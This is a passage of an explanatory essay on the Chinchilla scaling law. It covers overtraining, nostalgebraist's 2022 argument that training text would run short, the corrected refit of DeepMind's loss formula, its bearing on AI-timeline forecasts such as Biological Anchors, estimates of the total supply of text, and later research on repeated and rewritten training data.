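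These estimates extend DeepMind's formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to, which mostly had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Some people had suspected that a small model would eventually stop improving, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on up to 1,000, and none of them stopped improving. But a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of text overestimated how much the additional text would help. The predicted gap between the 8-billion and the 75-billion model is therefore probably too small, and the use needed to justify Llama 3 8B is probably more than 70 trillion tokens.

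The calculation also depends on how popular the model will be, which a developer can only guess when choosing its size before training. Operations are an imperfect measure of cost because chips often run less efficiently when serving users than in training. Graphcore Research's *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a summary of the paper, describes a second version of the calculation that works in money and accounts for such differences. It also notes that small models respond faster and fit more easily on a single chip, which the calculation leaves out.

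Overtraining soon became normal for small models. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-7B, an open research model, was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Llama 3 70B and almost all recent models with about 7 billion parameters were trained on more than 10 times the optimal amount, according to the paper.

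The mixture-of-experts models of 2026 achieve a similar saving in compute by a different method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 23 times as many total parameters as Chinchilla but needs less compute per token, if active parameters are a fair guide. These models don't save memory in the same way, because any token may need any expert and an operator has to keep all of them loaded. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes.

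A lower cost per token also doesn't guarantee a lower cost per answer, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the small V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it is allowed more reasoning tokens. Developers can therefore spend the savings from a smaller model on longer reasoning. That increases I, the number of tokens processed in use, which strengthens the case for keeping the number of active parameters low.

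## From summer 2022: would data run out, and what did that mean for AI timelines?

1a3orn's third consequence was that training large models would become an easier engineering task. 1a3orn wrote that gathering more good data would be "(I think) far easier" than splitting the computation for ever larger models across thousands of machines, but didn't estimate how much good text existed. In July 2022 nostalgebraist tried to do so in another LessWrong post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, and concluded that text might soon be the scarce input.

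### nostalgebraist's argument

The argument starts from DeepMind's loss formula, which adds a term for limited model size and a term for limited training text to a fixed 1.69. With the published constants, the two models come out as

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 (size) + 0.251 (data) = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 (size) + 0.163 (data) = 1.936

Adding parameters to Gopher could lower its loss by at most 0.052. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. If that is right, developers had spent two years making models larger when too little training data was the bigger problem.

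They would also need far more text. By the same formula, the compute Google used to train PaLM called for 6.7 trillion tokens, but Google had trained it on 0.78 trillion. nostalgebraist added up the text collections that AI companies had described in their papers and got about 3.2 trillion tokens, less than half of the 6.7 trillion. Specialised material such as computer code was even scarcer. nostalgebraist complained that the companies described their data so vaguely that an outsider could hardly tell whether the supply was running out.

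The 3.2 trillion figure covered collections that people had already assembled. It left out private messages, email, and speech in audio and video recordings, so it was closer to an inventory of those collections than an estimate of all existing text.

### What changes with the corrected formula

These sums rely on the parametric fit, the least reliable of DeepMind's three approaches. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they read the position and colour of each dot on a chart in DeepMind's paper and converted these into model size, compute and loss. This gave them data on 245 training runs, of which they used 240.

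DeepMind's formula fitted the recovered points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that it would have required roughly 600,000 training runs.

There were two causes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

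The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it changes nostalgebraist's sums considerably:

| Constants | Model | Fixed part | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| As published | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |
| Refitted | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 1.999 |
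| Refitted | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.973 |

Gopher's data term is still 2.6 times its size term, so more text would still have helped more than a larger model. But the claim about the infinitely large model fails, because on Gopher's text such a model would now reach a loss of 1.949 and beat Chinchilla. Using DeepMind's own constants without rounding is enough to overturn the claim, since the infinite model then reaches a loss of 1.914, compared with Chinchilla's 1.921.

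By the refitted formula, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla using only 300 billion tokens, which had looked impossible, but training it would take nearly seven times the compute. The true figure is probably higher, because such a model would have only 0.14 tokens per parameter. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit had the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, and did much worse than the formula predicts.

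The refitted formula also delays the data shortage. For PaLM's compute, it gives a model with about 154 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, so nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens would have been enough, though not for long. The formula requires more than 3.2 trillion once compute exceeds about 1.4 times PaLM's.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary on Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that many results based on the old fit might need revision, including some of Epoch's own. One result that changes is Nardo's (2022) calculation, in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, that Google wasted $9 million of the roughly $12 million it spent on training PaLM. With the refitted constants, the waste is about $5 million.

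### Later or sooner?

People forecasting advanced AI disagreed about whether the Chinchilla law should make them expect it later or sooner. 1a3orn had given no date. The dispute was mostly about Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the Biological Anchors report. Cotra estimated how large a model would have to be to do roughly as much computation as a human brain, then how much data training it would take, and then when somebody could afford the compute.

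For the second step, Cotra assumed that the data needed grows as N^0.8, relying largely on OpenAI's results. The Chinchilla law implies that it grows as N. For a model a thousand times larger, the difference is

1,000^0.8 ≈ 250 times the data, against 1,000 times.

Compute grows with N × D, so it rises about 250,000-fold in the first case and a million-fold in the second. When Cotra revised the forecast in 2022, she counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

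A reader objected that this made no sense. Developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only bring advanced AI closer. Another reader replied that both conclusions were valid under different assumptions. If a forecaster fixes the model size, because the brain supposedly shows what size is needed, training that model takes more compute under a law that requires more data per parameter. If the forecaster instead fixes the loss, the better method reaches it with less compute.

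For Gopher, the two answers are far apart. According to the refitted formula, training a model of Gopher's size compute-optimally would take 4.8 trillion tokens and about 16 times the compute DeepMind used. A model with 47 billion parameters, trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens, would reach Gopher's loss with half the compute DeepMind used.

Rohin Shah had drawn the same distinction in the *Alignment Newsletter* in July 2022. He thought the paper gave anyone extrapolating from recent progress a straightforward reason to expect advanced AI sooner, since it got better results from the same compute. In Cotra's framework, changing only the data requirement would make the predicted date later. Shah was unsure whether the required model size should change too, but saw no obvious reason in the paper to lower it.

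One of Shah's readers did see a reason. A person takes in far less text in a lifetime than the Chinchilla law would prescribe for a brain-sized model, so the brain may be too large for its training data, as Gopher was, and a smaller model trained on more text might match it. Shah found this reasonable. He suggested that evolution might have produced such a brain because a childhood twice as long gives an animal many more chances to die before it reproduces, which may be a greater disadvantage than having to feed a brain twice the size. But he pointed out that brains may learn better than artificial networks, in which case we can infer little about brains from a law measured on language models.

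Holding the loss fixed is the more natural choice for predicting what a language model will be able to do, because the loss at least measures the model's performance. But nobody knows what loss corresponds to human-level ability. Cotra used the brain because it gave her a target she could quantify, and if the forecast uses that target, it follows that the target is further away.

Nardo also argued for an earlier date on grounds that don't depend on either choice. People learn language from much less text than models do, which suggests that researchers could make models learn much more from each token. If data is the bottleneck, there is more to gain from better algorithms than people had thought. A commenter replied that researchers can know an improvement is possible without knowing how to make it, and that research can stall for years, whereas companies can plan to buy more chips.

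The correction at issue was rather small, because Cotra's exponent of 0.8 was already much closer to the Chinchilla law than to the Kaplan budgeting rule, under which a thousandfold larger model gets only about 13 times the text. The correction multiplies the compute required by four. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, growth makes up a factor of four in about 13 months.

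The report's much larger error was in the opposite direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, while Cotra had assumed 30 percent. In the retrospective's assessment, most of the report's premises were right, but its central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

### How much text there was

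Nardo also estimated when the text would run out. In a dataset of 45 language models published since 2018, N × D (parameters times training tokens) had been growing almost sevenfold a year. Nardo projected that trend forward and took nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens as the total supply. On those assumptions, the text would last until December 2023 if developers now followed the Chinchilla law, and until May 2025 if they carried on as before.

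Nardo used DeepMind's faulty fit here too, but correcting it moves the first date only to June 2024. The cap was the bigger problem, because in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly five times the supposed limit. FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web pages, is about as large, and RedPajama2, another open collection, has 30 trillion tokens. In 2022, one of Cotra's readers had worried that Biological Anchors called for 22 trillion data points for its median transformative model, far more than nostalgebraist had been able to find. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion in 2026, one and a half times that amount.

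1a3orn's guess about gathering data was a good one for several years. Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the amount of training text in leading models grew 110-fold, far more than their active parameters did. It's less clear that the engineering became easier. Smaller models are easier to split across machines, but budgets grew so much that Meta still had to coordinate up to 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B.

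Much of the extra text went into overtraining, which the Chinchilla law does not require. An extreme case is SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter.

The best-known estimate of the total supply comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?*. In 2022 they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. They had become more optimistic partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work as well as books and other curated sources.

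DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion, or a third of the lowest estimate. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal dense model with 15 trillion parameters would use all 300 trillion. Training it would take about 700 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate given by Astral Codex Ten, a run of that size would come around 2029. Overtraining, which uses more tokens per parameter, would use up the data sooner.

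Good text is already scarce, however. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) note in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that developers now discard most of the text they collect and train several times on the best of it. For subjects such as mathematics, or for languages with few speakers online, the supply can be orders of magnitude smaller than what a developer has the compute to train on.

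### Repeated and rewritten text

A commenter on 1a3orn's post pointed out in 2022 that a developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. The Chinchilla law can't predict how well this works, because it assumes that every token is new. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed an extension in which each repetition helps a little less than the one before but never does harm.

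Lovelace and colleagues found that it does. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, showing them the same text up to 16 times. The simplest version of their formula adds one term to DeepMind's:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and P is a fitted constant. Repeated text still lowers the data term, but the last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which is larger for bigger models and smaller collections. In the most accurate version, each further repetition does more damage than the one before.

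This changes how a developer should use a large amount of compute. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, DeepMind's formula gives a model with 700 million parameters, trained on the text 10 times. The new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 passes. The researchers trained both, and the larger model had the lower loss, 2.88 against 3.02. A shortage of text would therefore push developers back towards bigger models, the trend that 1a3orn expected to stop. In Nardo's projection, too, all further growth in compute went into parameters once the text ran out.

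Developers can also make repetition less harmful by increasing weight decay, a standard setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second remedy to strong weight decay. They trained models on each passage both as written and with randomly chosen tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million different tokens, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimated that with slightly more text, the method is worth about as much as having 1.3 times the data. It requires extra compute, which makes sense for a developer with plenty of chips and too little text, but a 30 percent gain would not postpone a shortage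 for long.

Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text harms larger models more than smaller ones. Videau and colleagues showed that DeepMind's formula leaves out this kind of interaction between model size and the amount of text.

The other way to stretch a supply of text is to have a language model rewrite it, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured what share of the training text should be rewrites, counting the compute spent producing them. For predicting general web text, the best share rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 percent at 10²² FLOPs.

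SmolLM2 had written these versions, yet at the largest budget the new model predicted text better than SmolLM2 did on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. Its average over all the sources was slightly worse. The experiment is weak evidence about a real shortage, because there was plenty of original text and SmolLM2 had already learned from 11 trillion tokens. Some of what it had learned probably reached the new model through the rewrites.

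A second experiment removed that advantage. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of original text. They trained a model on it, had that model rewrite the same text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites, so no outside knowledge could get in. With the originals alone, a 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after three passes. At every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the mixture gave a lower loss than the best run on originals alone.

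That is the most direct evidence so far that a developer can get more out of a fixed supply of text by using compute to rewrite it. But 5 billion tokens is about one six-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and the experiment doesn't show how much rewriting would add to a collection as large as DeepSeek's.
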